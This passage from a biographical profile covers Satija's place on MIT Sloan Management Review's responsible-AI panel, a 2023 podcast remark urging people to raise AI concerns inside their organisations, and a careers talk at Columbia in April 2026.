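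She is also a member of MIT Sloan Management Review's panel on responsible AI, which responds to statements about how organisations use the technology. The sources found don't include any of her answers. The panel's two 2024 articles on disclosure and the AI Act don't quote her, nor does MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, from October of that year. The ACLU has an author page for her, which suggests that she has written for it, but no source found gives a title or date.

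When Ransbotham asked in the 2023 podcast what listeners in companies and governments should do, Satija told them to raise these problems inside their own organisations, because many of the important decisions happen "behind closed doors". Her latest known engagement was the Columbia careers talk in April 2026.
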